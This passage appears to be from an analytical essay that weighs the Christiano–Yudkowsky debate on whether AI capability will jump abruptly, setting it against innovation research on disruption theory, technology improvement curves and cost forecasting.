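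According to this reply, capability jumped, but the jump did not have a sudden effect. Yudkowsky and Christiano also place present-day AI at different points in the analogy. For Yudkowsky, the Wright Flyer corresponds to the future arrival of general AI. For Christiano, it corresponds to something like AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, and AI is now in the equivalent of the long period of improvement between the Flyer and the airliner.

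Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, questions whether first versions must have a small impact. He agrees that the first general AI will be poor compared with later ones, but it could still be far better at thinking than any AI before it. He sees no physical mechanism that would rule out such a leap for every new technology. How much a prototype can do depends on how that technology works.

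The nuclear pile shows how a smooth change in a design can produce an abrupt change in its behaviour. Let k be the average number of further neutrons that each neutron in the pile gives rise to. If k is below 1, a single neutron leads to a total of

1/(1 − k) neutrons,

which is 100 when k is 0.99 and 1,000 when k is 0.999. If k is above 1, the number keeps growing until something stops it. The builders could raise k little by little, but crossing 1 changed what the pile did. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to AI that improves itself. The first pile had little direct effect on the world, however, since it supplied no useful power.

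The atomic bomb that followed was a jump in capability, and its effect was sudden. Christiano accepts it as the most extreme case he knows of, but finds it less extreme than what Yudkowsky expects from AI. He notes that the Manhattan Project took years and cost tens of billions of dollars, and that the United States accounted for about 35 percent of the world's spending on munitions. The bomb extended the lead of a country that was already ahead. Christiano also thinks that, even after a few more years and a few tens of billions more, the gain in destruction per dollar would have been significant but "not totally insane". Yudkowsky replies that one can always find some graph on which the bomb looks like business as usual, especially by dividing the destruction by the whole industry's spending.

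Bitcoin supports the claim about precursors better than the claim about sudden effects. Yudkowsky says that no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin had 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Earlier proposals such as b-money and bit gold contained several of the ideas, but nobody turned them into working currencies. Yudkowsky adds that improving e-gold, an earlier digital currency, by 10 percent would have achieved nothing, because e-gold was already illegal. Only a design that could escape regulators was of any use. But Bitcoin, which appeared in 2009, took about twelve years to reach a total value of a trillion dollars, so observers had years of warning.

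Amazon is a weaker example. Yudkowsky asks which earlier company had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10 percent of Amazon's market value. But market value depends on market share, and a slightly better retailer can win most of a market. In a discussion among Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, the researcher Carl Shulman similarly argues that large companies and winner-take-all markets turn differences in chief executives' ability into much larger differences in their income. Shulman expects the leader in an advanced technology to be months to a few years ahead of its followers, and a few firms to hold most of the market. Amazon is therefore evidence about how concentrated the AI industry might become, but only weak evidence about whether AI capability will jump.

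### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky gives the most weight to human evolution. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of human "brain tech" but less than 10 percent of the impact. Christiano again answers that evolution did not select animals for usefulness.

Yudkowsky agrees that this difference between evolution and AI developers should change the shape of the curve, but thinks Christiano has no good reason to conclude that it will be smooth. Whatever evolution was selecting for, it turned an ape brain into a human one with a limited number of genetic changes. That brain could do physics, chemistry and metallurgy, none of which played any part in its evolution. Yudkowsky argues that there must therefore be some mind designs that gain many new abilities at once from a small change. AI developers could come across such a design too, although he allows that today's methods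 might progress more smoothly.

The strength of this argument depends on what changed between apes and humans. Christiano thinks it was mainly brain size, or more of the changes already happening among primates. He notes that brains grew at an accelerating rate in both primates and birds, which suggests that any important threshold came well before chimpanzees. Yudkowsky objects that if size were enough, larger animals should have become intelligent first. An elephant's brain weighs three to four times as much as a human's, and a large dinosaur could have supported a bigger brain with a smaller share of its resources. Cotra and Christiano respond that elephants have far fewer connections between neurons, and that much of a large brain is used to operate a large body.

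Yudkowsky's own explanation is that the brain's methods of processing information improved over a very long time, until the benefits of a bigger brain outweighed its drawbacks. When Cotra pressed him, he said his view did not require a major new method to have appeared between chimpanzees and humans. She later argued that this should make him more open to AI reaching human level through steady scaling. He answered that the Wright Flyer did not need a new kind of steel to be the first machine of its kind to fly.

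Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, summarised the gradualist reading as a cultural threshold. Human brains became just good enough for knowledge to accumulate from one generation to the next, and that knowledge eventually produced spaceships. On this reading, the effect was sudden by evolutionary standards, but individual brains didn't suddenly become much more capable. The example still shows that a small biological difference can lead to an enormous difference in power. But it is a single case, and nobody in the debate could establish which of the two readings is right.

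### Secrets

The investor Peter Thiel uses the word "secret" for something important that people could know but few do. He argues that founders need to believe in secrets, since otherwise they would have no reason to think they could find an opportunity everyone else has missed.

Yudkowsky accuses Christiano of assuming that there will be no secrets of this kind about how to build advanced AI. For takeoff to be gradual, he says, nobody can spend $1 billion on the approach that works before someone else has spent $100 million on it. That requires many powerful groups to know which approach works and to invest in it as soon as it becomes profitable. Yudkowsky compares this to a world where vaccine factories were ready when Covid-19 appeared because investors had worked out in advance how valuable they would be. In the real world, he argues, important advances often occur where there is too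 little investment for projects to overlap. Even if a trillion dollars were going into AI research, someone could be developing the decisive prototype outside the areas that receive most of the money.

Whether the Wright brothers had a secret depends on what others at the time believed. Bensinger contrasts two accounts. In one, the brothers knew something valuable that their contemporaries had missed. In the other, plenty of people knew that there were discoveries to be made about flight but that these would not bring much money, and the Wrights were unusual mainly in caring about flight for its own sake. Christiano leans toward the second account. He allows that the brothers "knew a bit of stuff", but believes that valuable inventions generally take a lot of work.

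Yudkowsky accepts that inventions often take a lot of work, but says Christiano's argument needs several further assumptions: that advanced AI will cost about $100 billion, that several groups will invest $10 billion first, and that the $10 billion will already buy much of the benefit. He thinks some problems take 20 or 200 people to solve, and that teams of core researchers often don't work well beyond about 50 people.

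Successful startups may support only part of Yudkowsky's argument. Their founders often saw something that much larger companies had missed, which is evidence that secrets exist. But they may have found an unserved group of customers, as the disk-drive entrants did, rather than made a technical discovery, and finding new customers isn't evidence that capability jumps.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, raised Thiel's own investments as a test. They had made a great deal of money, but Karnofsky had the impression in 2021 that none of the startups working on ambitious physical technology had come close to its founders' vision. SpaceX, which Thiel's fund backed, is arguably an exception. More broadly, Karnofsky did not see how he could give more than a 5 percent chance to the kind of jump Yudkowsky describes without giving similar odds to countless startups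 that also claimed to be about to transform an industry.

Yudkowsky had heard that Steve Jobs searched for a successor at Apple who was nearly as good as he was and could not find one at any price. He asked whether it was consistent to expect the best AI project to have a close rival if even the best person among billions has none. Shulman answered that very few people are exceptional in several ways at once, as one would expect from statistics on human abilities. Christiano thought that other technologies and past results in AI were much closer comparisons than chief executives.

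### The choice of comparison class

According to Yudkowsky, Christiano's essay treats smooth progress as the default and explains away each case of abrupt progress as an exception. He says the essay's model is a highly competitive manufacturing industry, where many companies add small improvements that together raise some benchmark by perhaps 10 percent a year. He complains that Christiano never argues that AI is that kind of industry. Someone could write the opposite essay, with fast takeoff as the default and a list of reasons why each argument for slow takeoff might fail.

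The complaint about the essay is fair, because the essay explains why the exceptions may not apply more than why the smooth cases do. In the debate, Christiano listed early computers, semiconductors, aeroplanes, rockets, cars, trains, factories, solar panels and genome sequencing. He said that nobody had chosen these examples for their smoothness, and asked Yudkowsky to name any technology besides nuclear weapons that had the kind of abrupt impact he expected from AI. Yudkowsky answered that he could just as easily name the Wright Flyer, and that people who like smooth graphs can always find some industry that has one.

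They agreed that much of their disagreement came from one of them thinking of AI as an innovation and the other as an industry. Christiano believes that innovations rarely have a large impact until they have grown into industries, and that deep learning was already doing so. The aeroplane fits his view but also partly supports the other, because the innovation was abrupt and its impact came through an industry that grew gradually. Trading examples could not show how common each pattern is. That would require counting cases in a set of technologies chosen before looking at how they developed.

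Bensinger doubts that even a good count would be very informative. He argues that if someone in 1800 had learned that a new kind of physics would make it possible to destroy a city with one bomb, they could have inferred almost nothing about the bomb's power from statistics on the size of boats and buildings. He compares relying on such statistics to walking into a bookshop and worrying that most shops don't sell books. He thinks that once someone knows AI can do what human minds do, they should reason from human minds.

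The AI researcher Rohin Shah replies that people who lack detailed knowledge should start from base rates. If 1 technology in 20 had made an abrupt jump, Shah would start with a 5 percent chance for AI and then adjust for whatever was special about it. He would make a large adjustment for nuclear weapons because they relied on entirely new physics, but he saw nothing comparable in AI, which looked to him like larger versions of existing systems. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, adds that history can be informative even when the technologies have little in common, because it can show how rarely people make great leaps of insight and whether they tend to overestimate how different a new technology will be.

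Shah's method is sound, but the 5 percent was an illustration, not a measurement. The method also doesn't resolve the main disagreement, because Yudkowsky believes that general intelligence is different enough to justify a large adjustment and Shah does not. *The Problem*, a later argument for abrupt progress, instead cites AI's own record in board games and protein structure prediction.

### Testing the claim about crowded fields

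Even if Christiano defines a field by its task, he still has to say how many people must work on that task for the field to count as crowded. He admitted he was unsure which fields qualified. For example, he counted DeepMind's protein-folding program AlphaFold as evidence against his view, but could not say how strong the evidence was because he did not know how many people had worked on earlier programs.

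Yudkowsky mocked the flexibility of such rules by comparing them to the claim that a coin always lands heads on "Heady" occasions, where identifying a Heady occasion includes checking how the coin landed. A reader of *observed patterns around major technological advancements* made a similar complaint about both sides, saying that anyone can find the pattern they want in history by choosing the technology, the period and the measure.

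The claim is testable if someone fixes these choices beforehand, and Christiano partly did so. He considered machine translation fairly crowded, and said it would count significantly against his view if DeepMind beat Google's other AI laboratory there the following year by a factor of ten in computing power. He expected the largest gains from a single clever idea to shrink as a field grew, to less than a factor of ten in fields as crowded as translation and less than two for tasks that would transform the economy. He also accepted a past result as evidence against his view. By his reading, the paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, reported gains of roughly a hundredfold in English–German translation and tenfold in English–French.

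Carrying out such a test is harder. Companies seldom pay to reproduce an old result with less computing power, and Yudkowsky doubted that anyone would publish the figures for an expensive model. Christiano also made a broader claim, that every economically important use of AI will have attracted heavy investment, but he meant it to hold only once the stakes were much higher than in 2021. Yudkowsky objected that this made the claim impossible to falsify for the time being, and that on his own view the world could end before then. Yudkowsky's position was no easier to test, since it allowed for jumps without saying when they would come. Christiano told him that he could not claim events he had not predicted as proof that he was right.

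Christiano and Yudkowsky both gave probabilities for one event, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by AI. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that it would come before AI drove sustained growth in world output of 7 percent a year. Yudkowsky gave about 65 percent that it would come before the end of the world if that was far off, and 40 percent if it was only about five years away. If we treat the two forecasts as being about the same event, a proof before such growth would favour Yudkowsky's by a factor of between 1.2 and 2. That would be weak evidence, and in the same debate both men had questioned how closely a proof in pure mathematics was connected to the kind of AI they were arguing about.

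## How well disruption theory fits the evidence

Innovation researchers have tested Christensen's theory by counting how many cases fit it. King and Baatartogtokh re-examined cases that Christensen had chosen, while Sood and Tellis followed every technology that reached the market in seven industries. Most of their results are about which firms win and lose, so they bear on leadership change. A few also bear on whether new technologies start out worse than old ones, as Christiano believes, and on how soon a better technology changes what people use.

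### Christensen's own examples

In 2006 Christensen answered critics by arguing that statistical studies use measures too blunt to detect disruption, and that detailed case histories support the theory. King and Baatartogtokh took up this argument by examining the 77 cases in *The Innovator's Dilemma* and its 2003 sequel, *The Innovator's Solution*, which Christensen wrote with Michael Raynor. They broke the theory into four elements and asked 79 experts whether each was present in the cases they knew. King (2017), in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, puts the number at 82. More than half of the experts were academics, and the rest had written histories of the industries, analysed them for investors or worked in them.

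King and Baatartogtokh did not mention disruption until the end of each interview. They asked, among other things, whether products had been improving faster than most customers could absorb, and whether leading firms had "floundered", meaning lost significant market share. When experts on the same case disagreed about an element of the theory, King and Baatartogtokh counted it as present, which favoured Christensen.

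| Element | Cases where it held | Share of 77 | A case where it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 53 | 69% | Local butchers before centralised meatpacking |
| Incumbents overshot their customers' needs | 17 | 22% | Surgeons before endoscopy |
| Incumbents were able to respond | 47 | 61% | Postal services facing email |
| Incumbents floundered | 48 | 62% | Business lenders facing credit scoring |
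| All four | 7 | 9% | |

The seven cases with all four elements include Amazon and the accounting program QuickBooks. Christensen treats the elements as parts of one mechanism, so they should tend to occur together. If they were unrelated, the expected number of cases with all four would be

77 × 53/77 × 17/77 × 47/77 × 48/77 ≈ 4.5.

Seven such cases is more than the 4.5 expected if the elements were unrelated, but unrelated elements would still produce seven or more about one time in eight. This weak clustering doesn't prove that the elements are unconnected, because Christensen picked all 77 cases as examples of disruption, and that selection can hide a connection that exists among industries in general.

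Overshoot was the element most often missing. Incumbents floundered in 48 cases but overshot in only 17, so at least 31 floundered without overshooting. King and Baatartogtokh had expected overshoot to be common in computing, but their experts thought it infrequent even there. Customers found uses for faster networks as the networks improved, and Apple used the first Macintosh's processing power to run a graphical interface that beginners could understand. A doctor asked about surgery wondered whether overshoot would mean "too little risk of death". AI could resemble these cases. If users keep finding valuable uses for more capable systems, a cheap but weaker rival is less likely to attract them, and the company with the best system is harder to displace.

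The experts gave other reasons why established firms lost ground. American steelmakers had promised pensions and health care that they could not afford once trade barriers fell. In at least 40 percent of the cases, changing conditions favoured larger operations, as when railways let a few big meatpackers supply the whole country.

In at least 30 percent of the cases, incumbents were outnumbered. Suppose 10 established firms and 190 newcomers all look for the best way to sell something online, and each has the same chance of finding it. The winner will be a newcomer 95 percent of the time, even though newcomers are no better at searching. People who cite startups that beat giants as evidence about takeoff should therefore ask how many startups tried. A newcomer's victory may reflect the number of firms searching rather than a secret the winner knew or an unusually large advance it made.

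### Disputes over the count

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, thought requiring all four elements was too literal a test. In *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption*, on the blog Digitopoly, he argued that the theory applies only where incumbents were steadily improving, since Christensen set out to explain why well-managed firms fail. He would therefore drop the 24 cases without steady improvement rather than count them against the theory. Gans also considered overshoot peripheral, because a firm can serve its present customers perfectly and still lose to an entrant. He proposed counting how many incumbents in the other 53 cases suffered a blow from which they never recovered, a stricter standard than floundering.

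The published totals do not determine the result of that test. Even under the looser standard, incumbents may have floundered in anywhere from 24 to 48 of the 53 cases (45 to 91 percent).

Baatartogtokh replied that overshoot is essential because it explains why entrants find neglected customers. He also pointed out that Christensen and Raynor had chosen the cases, which made the test unusually favourable to them. His reply is a convincing defence of what the study tested, because Christensen and Raynor wrote that improvement "almost always" outstrips what customers can use. The experts disagreed in 60 of 77 cases. But Gans's version, in which a firm misses a threat because it is attending to existing customers, could still be correct, and the low count of seven is weaker evidence against it.

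In *Debating Disruptive Innovation*, Vázquez Sampere, Bienenstock and Zuckerman responded to the study in separate essays. Vázquez Sampere objected that the theory has more than four elements, that 79 experts are too few for 77 industries, and that more than 40 earlier articles had already tested the theory. The small number of experts is a weakness, because many cases must have depended on one person's judgement. Still, overshoot could have been present in most of the 77 cases only if the experts had wrongly judged it absent in at least 22.

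### Predictions that failed

Explaining past cases is easier than predicting new ones, and several of Christensen's predictions went wrong. In 1995 Bower and Christensen warned that makers of 2.5-inch disk drives were neglecting the new 1.8-inch drive, much as earlier firms had neglected smaller drives. When Gary Marks, a marketing executive at Conner Peripherals, publicly disagreed, they answered that he was making "exactly the mistake we warn against". According to King and Baatartogtokh, by 2015 2.5-inch and 3.5-inch drives dominated the industry and production of 1.8-inch drives had stopped.

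In 2003 Christensen and Raynor predicted that ultrasound would disrupt X-ray and other radiation imaging. Instead, X-ray tomography and then magnetic resonance imaging improved so much that ultrasound stayed limited to specialised uses such as prenatal care. The head of medical imaging at a large American hospital told King and Baatartogtokh that there was "no chance" of ultrasound displacing radiation imaging in the foreseeable future. Christensen also expected the iPhone to fail. He later described it as disruptive to personal computers rather than to other phones, which King regards as an explanation made up after the event.

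Four or five missed predictions would not refute a theory that also made many good ones, and nobody in this dispute has published a full list of its correct and incorrect predictions. But the ultrasound case reveals a weakness in Christensen and Raynor's assumption that a new technology which starts out worse and improves will reach the level mainstream users need. Whether it does depends on the difference between two growth rates, and small errors in either rate matter a great deal.

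Suppose a product has half the performance that mainstream customers need and improves by 20 percent a year. By the formula given earlier for disruptive products, it will be good enough in about 8 years if customers' needs grow by 10 percent a year, and in about 16 years if they grow by 15 percent. If they grow by 20 percent, it will never catch up. Forecasts of takeoff have the same problem. A smooth curve gives people warning that a system is improving, but they can't use it to predict precisely when the system will be able to replace an alternative, especially one that is also improving.

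### Circular definitions and selected cases

In *Disruptive Technology Reconsidered* (2004), the marketing scholar Erwin Danneels asked how anyone can tell in advance whether a technology is disruptive. He found no clear criteria in Christensen's work. If a technology counts as disruptive only after it displaces incumbents, the claim that disruptive technologies displace incumbents is true by definition and can't be used to make predictions.

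Christensen described disruptive technologies as typically simpler, cheaper, more reliable and more convenient than established ones, but Danneels doubted that these traits were necessary. DVDs always had better pictures than videocassettes, digital cameras cost more to buy than film cameras, and Amazon began in the mainstream book market. Danneels proposed defining a disruptive technology as one that changes the measures on which firms compete, as small disk drives did when size began to matter more than capacity. Even this definition is hard to apply to products such as cars, which buyers judge on many measures at once, including speed, safety, fuel use and comfort. AI systems also have many separate abilities, so anyone claiming that one system has overtaken another needs to say on which measure.

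Danneels also objected that all of Christensen's case studies were of technologies that succeeded. Others that might have looked disruptive failed, such as the Iridium satellite phone system. Without the failures, the case studies can show that a technology can succeed by this route, but not how often that happens. The examples in the takeoff debate have the same defect, since the Wright Flyer, Bitcoin and the technologies on Christiano's list of smooth progress are all famous because they worked.

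Christensen had an answer to this complaint for disk drives. His data covered every drive introduced during the period. "It was not a sample. It was a census," he told Harvard Magazine (*Clayton Christensen on disruptive innovation*, 2014). A census rules out the possibility that he picked convenient firms within the industry, but it cannot show that other industries work the same way, and Christensen himself wrote that no industry in the history of business had changed as pervasively and relentlessly as disk drives.

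### Lepore and the fate of Seagate

The historian Jill Lepore argued in the *New Yorker* in 2014 that Christensen had misread even the industries he knew best. Slate's *Clayton Christensen and Disruptive Innovation* (2014) summarises her point that Seagate was still a leading drive maker while many of the firms that had challenged it were gone. Electronic Design's *Lepore challenges 'The Innovator's Dilemma,' Christensen responds* reports her figures, in which Seagate's sales doubled between 1989 and 1990 to $2.4 billion, more than those of all its American competitors combined. She also blamed U.S. Steel's troubles more on labour problems than on minimills.

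Lepore criticised Christensen for counting a disk-drive maker as successful if its revenue reached $50 million, in 1987 dollars, in any year between 1977 and 1989, whatever happened to it later. In Deloitte's *Of waves and ripples*, Raynor replied that every definition of business success is somewhat arbitrary, and that Lepore had not shown that a different one would change the findings. He also compared U.S. Steel with Nucor, which used minimills. Between 1966 and 2012, U.S. Steel's revenue rose from $4.4 billion to $19.3 billion, while Nucor's rose from $21 million to $19.4 billion.

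Nucor's rise is impressive, and Raynor is right that U.S. Steel's survival doesn't disprove it. But Nucor took 46 years to overcome a lead of about 200 to 1, which makes steel a poor precedent for a sudden change of leadership. An expert on the disk-drive industry told King and Baatartogtokh that Seagate's slowness with 3.5-inch drives fit Christensen's theory and lost it the lead for a time, but that Seagate and its rivals usually responded well to such threats. King also cites two earlier studies of disk drives, the industry where the theory began, that found evidence against its basic predictions. He co-wrote one of them.

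Raynor defended the theory by saying that it explains how entrants succeed, not why incumbents fail. This is a weaker claim than the one he and Christensen made in 2003, when they wrote that disruptors are on a path that will "ultimately crush the incumbents". Anyone who uses disruption theory to predict that today's leading AI companies will lose their position needs the stronger claim, which has much less support.

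In 2018 Christensen and three co-authors replied more fully to critics. They acknowledged some results that the original theory had not predicted and described how they had revised it. For example, one newspaper kept its lead by setting up a separate digital business when readers moved online, so Christensen and his colleagues accepted that an incumbent can survive disruption if it gives a new unit enough independence. They also concluded that no innovation is disruptive in itself. The internet, for example, helped catalogue retailers do what they already did but threatened shops that could not use it to lower their costs.

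These revisions make the theory more realistic but harder to test. A forecaster must now know how a technology fits each firm's business, and a wrong prediction can be blamed on misjudging the fit. Christensen and colleagues found 1,024 academic articles that cited the theory's founding works between 1993 and 2016, but complained that most researchers cite it only in passing.

### Every technology in seven markets

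To avoid selecting technologies by their success, Sood and Tellis included every technology ever sold in seven markets, even those that never got beyond a niche. This gave them 36 technologies across electric lighting, data transfer, computer memory, printers, display monitors, music recording and painkillers. They compared technologies on one main measure per market, such as light per watt or dots per square inch, using the best product available at each date. The percentages below come from their 2010 working paper. The version they published in *Marketing Science* in 2011 has the same sample size and main conclusions.

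They classed 17 of the technologies as lower attacks, which performed worse than the dominant technology when they entered the market, and the other 19 as upper attacks. Christensen would expect lower attacks to come mainly from entrants and to be cheap. But entrants made only 8 of the 17 (47 percent), and only 2 (12 percent) were priced below the dominant technology. Upper attacks were cheaper just as rarely. New technologies generally cost more at first, whether or not they performed better.

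To find out what makes disruption more likely, Sood and Tellis used a hazard model. A hazard is the chance that something will happen in a given year if it hasn't happened yet. Using hazards avoids treating a technology that has been on sale for five years as if it had had as much time to overtake its rivals as one that has been on sale for eighty. In simplified form, their model for the displacement of the leading firm is

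ln h(t) = b(t) + β₁E + β₂L + β₃C + other factors.

Here h(t) is the hazard t years after a technology enters, and b(t) is the part that depends only on time. E is 1 if an entrant introduced the technology and 0 if an incumbent did. L is 1 for a lower attack, and C is 1 if the technology was cheaper than the dominant one. The other factors include firm size and how much the technology improved in the previous year. A coefficient β multiplies the hazard by e^β, so a negative coefficient means displacement is less likely.

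Sood and Tellis estimated β₁ at −3.02, so a technology from an entrant had about one-twentieth the hazard of an otherwise similar one from an incumbent. They estimated the coefficient for lower attacks at −2.60, which gives a lower attack about one-fourteenth the hazard of an upper attack. Both results contradict Christensen. A lower price raised the hazard by about 40 percent, as he would expect, but only about four of the 36 technologies were cheaper when they entered.

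The raw rates differ much less. Technologies from incumbents overtook the dominant technology 63 percent of the time, against 57 percent for those from entrants. They displaced the leading firm 29 percent of the time, against 16 percent. Only eight technologies displaced a leading firm at all, and the paper's percentages imply that they were distributed as follows:

| Technologies that displaced the leading firm | Lower attacks | Upper attacks |
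|---|---|---|
| Introduced by an entrant | 2 of 8 | 1 of 11 |
| Introduced by an incumbent | 3 of 9 | 2 of 8 |

In these counts, lower attacks succeeded slightly more often than upper attacks, 5 times in 17 against 3 in 19. The model gives the opposite result because it also adjusts for time and the other factors, but eight successes are too few to estimate so many effects reliably. The safer conclusion is that neither being new nor starting out worse gave a technology a clear advantage. Christensen's typical story, in which an entrant with an inferior product brings down the leader, happened twice among the 36 technologies.

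Sood and Tellis counted any firm already selling in the market as an incumbent, however small its share. When an incumbent's technology displaced the leader, that incumbent could therefore have been a minor rival. Their result is evidence against the idea that outsiders usually win, but not against the idea that market leaders get displaced. They also did not test the changes in disk drive size from which Christensen built his theory.

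To test whether the model could predict displacement, they also left out each technology in turn and forecast its outcome from the other 35. At the moment of entry, the model correctly identified 63 percent of the technologies that would displace a leading firm and 71 percent of those that would not. Because only 8 of the 36 technologies displaced a leading firm, these rates amount to 13 warnings, of which 5 were right. Such a model may help a company decide which rivals to watch, but it would be a weak basis for a confident forecast about AI.

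### Do new technologies start out worse?

In Sood and Tellis's data, 19 of 36 technologies (53 percent) were already better than the dominant one when they entered the market. This seems at first to contradict Christiano's claim that new ideas usually start out worse.

However, Sood and Tellis dated each technology's entry from its first commercial product, even if scientists had described the principle decades earlier. A technology that spent twenty years as a poor laboratory prototype and went on sale only once it beat its rivals would therefore count as an upper attack. Christiano's claim could still be true of that technology if we count from its invention, but people who followed only the products on sale would have had no warning.

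The comparison is also unclear for the first technology in each market. Sood and Tellis classed the incandescent bulb of 1879 as a lower attack, although it was the earliest of the five kinds of electric lamp in their data. If we exclude the first technology in all seven markets and make the assumption most favourable to Christiano, that all seven were classed as upper attacks, 12 of the remaining 29 (41 percent) would still have entered with better performance. The claim would therefore still have many exceptions.

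Price makes a bigger difference. Of the 19 technologies that outperformed the dominant technology when they entered the market, 17 were more expensive than it, and some may have offered less performance for the money. Sood and Tellis examined this for printers by measuring resolution per dollar instead of resolution alone. By that measure, four of the five printing technologies were worse than the dominant one when they entered. Christiano mostly has measures of this kind in mind, such as the cost of travelling a mile. His claim may therefore be true of performance per dollar but false of the best performance available at any price, though one market is too few to be sure.

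Which of those measures matters more for takeoff depends on the concern. For predicting when AI will transform the economy, cost per unit of useful work matters most, and a new method may well start out behind. If the danger comes from a single system that can do something no earlier system could, the best performance at any price matters more. In that case the record gives little assurance that a new method will first appear in a weaker form, although an upper attack is not necessarily a capability jump.

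Starting out worse was also a poor sign of later success, since only six of the 17 lower attacks overtook the dominant technology during the period studied. Christiano's examples of solar power, digital computers and deep learning all caught up, but an observer at the time would have had to distinguish them from a larger number of inferior technologies that stayed inferior.

### Old technologies that survive

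A new technology can outperform an old one without replacing it in the market. Dot-matrix printers, for example, stayed on sale alongside laser and inkjet printers because they still suited some users. Sood and Tellis found that 20 of the 36 technologies surpassed the dominant technology on the main measure of performance, but only eight of those also displaced the leading firm. Displacement came about ten years after the new technology moved ahead in performance, and sales usually shifted at about the same time as the displacement or soon afterwards.

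In four cases, two in lighting and two in computer memory, a technology that had been overtaken later regained the lead, sometimes after years of stagnation followed by a burst of improvement. Sood and Tellis concluded in a 2014 summary for managers that the chances of being disrupted are rather low, and that companies should not give up on a new technology too early.

Later researchers have treated incumbents' survival as a normal outcome. Chandrasekaran, Tellis and James (2021), in *Ensuring Market Entry or Survival During Disruptive Technology Innovation*, found that disruption is frequent but not inevitable when a successor technology enters. Some customers use both technologies for a while, and others, especially in developing countries, skip the old one. Incumbents can sometimes avoid disruption by selling to the people who use both. *Disruptive Timing*, a more recent paper in *Management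 Science*, distinguishes five kinds of disruption: perfect, postponed, passing, phased and partial. It argues that researchers have concentrated on the perfect kind and neglected cases in which disruption is temporary or incomplete.

This evidence gives reason to doubt that a jump in AI's capability would have an equally sudden effect on the economy. In most of these markets, customers took years to adopt a technology that was better on the main measure, if they adopted it at all. The evidence is less relevant to Yudkowsky's scenario of an AI that can act without waiting for anyone to adopt it, since none of the 36 technologies could do that.

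## Whether other technologies improve smoothly or in jumps

A technology that enters the market behind its rivals can catch up through many small improvements or a few large ones. Christiano expects small improvements wherever many people are working on a problem, while Yudkowsky thinks there is no reason in history to assume them. Researchers who have measured the pace of improvement also disagree. Those who tracked the best product on sale found long periods without progress and then sharp gains, while those who tracked costs found fairly steady declines.

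### Steps and waits

A common theory in innovation research is that a technology's performance follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly while engineers master the technology, then quickly, and then leveling off as it nears its limits. In 2005, Sood and Tellis tested this on 14 technologies used in computer memory, monitors, printers and data transfer. They found that performance typically stayed flat for a long time and then rose sharply, which doesn't fit an S-curve or any other smooth curve.

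They then worked with two statisticians, Gareth James and Ji Zhu, to build this pattern into a forecasting model called Step And Wait. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) applies the model to 25 technologies in six markets, with 804 years of data in all. As in their work on disruption, they used one measure of performance for each market, such as energy per kilogram for car batteries.

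The model treats a technology's history as a series of upward steps with flat periods between them. One half of the model predicts how large the next step will be, and the other half predicts how long it will take to arrive. In simplified form,

expected step = M · a · exp(rT + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

expected wait = K · w · exp(sJ + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + …)

Step sizes are on a logarithmic scale, so a step of 0.69 doubles performance. M and K are the same for all technologies, while a and w differ. A technology with a small a tends to improve in small steps, and one with a small w tends to improve often. T is the wait before the step, and J is the size of the step before the wait. The x's are characteristics such as the year the technology was introduced and the number of technologies competing with it. The other letters are coefficients that the researchers estimated from the data.

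The model estimates a and w by combining a technology's own history with the typical values for other technologies. It can therefore make a forecast for a technology that has only just appeared, and it gives the technology's own history more weight as that history gets longer.

Sood and colleagues tested the model by setting aside the last five years of data for each technology and forecasting them from the rest. They did the same with several smooth curves and with a "no change" forecast, in which performance stayed where it was. The table gives the median error, with and without the characteristics x.

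| Forecasting method | Without characteristics | With characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential curve (Moore's law) | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Logistic curve | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Bass curve | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gompertz curve | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| No change | 0.24 | – |
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Step And Wait had the smallest error in both columns. But the no-change forecast beat every smooth curve in both columns and did almost as well as the simpler version of Step And Wait. When Sood and colleagues measured errors as percentages, the no-change forecast did slightly better than the full Step And Wait model, with a median error of 6 percent against 7 percent.

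These results are good evidence that the best product on sale often remains the best for several years, but weaker evidence that technologies improve in jumps, because the steps can be small. By the model's estimates, magnetic storage improved by about 40 percent every 15 months, which would look like a smooth curve on a graph covering several decades. The incandescent bulb went about 20 years between improvements of roughly 12 percent, so its progress was uneven, but the improvements were too small to call jumps.

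### Competition between technologies

Sood and colleagues found that a technology with more competitors improves in smaller steps, with longer waits between them. Their coefficients are −0.11 for step size and 0.42 for waiting time, so an increase in competition that shrinks the expected step by 10 percent lengthens the expected wait by about half and slows average progress by about 40 percent.

The smaller steps fit Christiano's claim that giant jumps are rare in crowded fields, but the longer waits fit less well, since he expects such fields to make steady progress. The model counts rival technologies, not the people or companies working on them. Sood and colleagues suggest that rival technologies divide a limited supply of money and researchers, so each has fewer breakthroughs. If so, their result concerns technologies that are short of researchers, which is nearly the opposite of what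 Christiano means by a crowded field.

Christiano also defines a field by its task. If five kinds of monitor each improve slightly at different times, the best monitor overall may improve more often than any single kind does. Testing his claim properly would require data on how much people were spending on each task, but Sood and colleagues had no data on research spending.

In their data, technologies introduced more recently improved more often, but also in larger steps. This contradicts one simple explanation of how progress becomes smooth, which is that steps get smaller and more frequent as technology advances.

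### Costs as a random walk

The evidence for steady progress comes mainly from costs. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, milk and a large number of industrial chemicals. They let yₜ be the logarithm of a technology's cost in year t and assumed that

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ.

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper, and nₜ is a random surprise drawn from a bell curve. Without the surprises, the cost would fall by the same percentage every year, as in Moore's law. The surprises turn this steady decline into a random walk with drift.

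In a random walk, a surprise changes the forecast permanently. If solar panels become 20 percent cheaper than expected this year, the forecast price for every later year falls by 20 percent too. If we instead fit a straight line through the data and treat each year's departure from it as temporary, an unusually good year is a reason to expect a worse one afterwards.

Because the surprises accumulate, forecasts get worse the further ahead they look. If a forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and forecasts τ years ahead, the average squared error is

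(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m),

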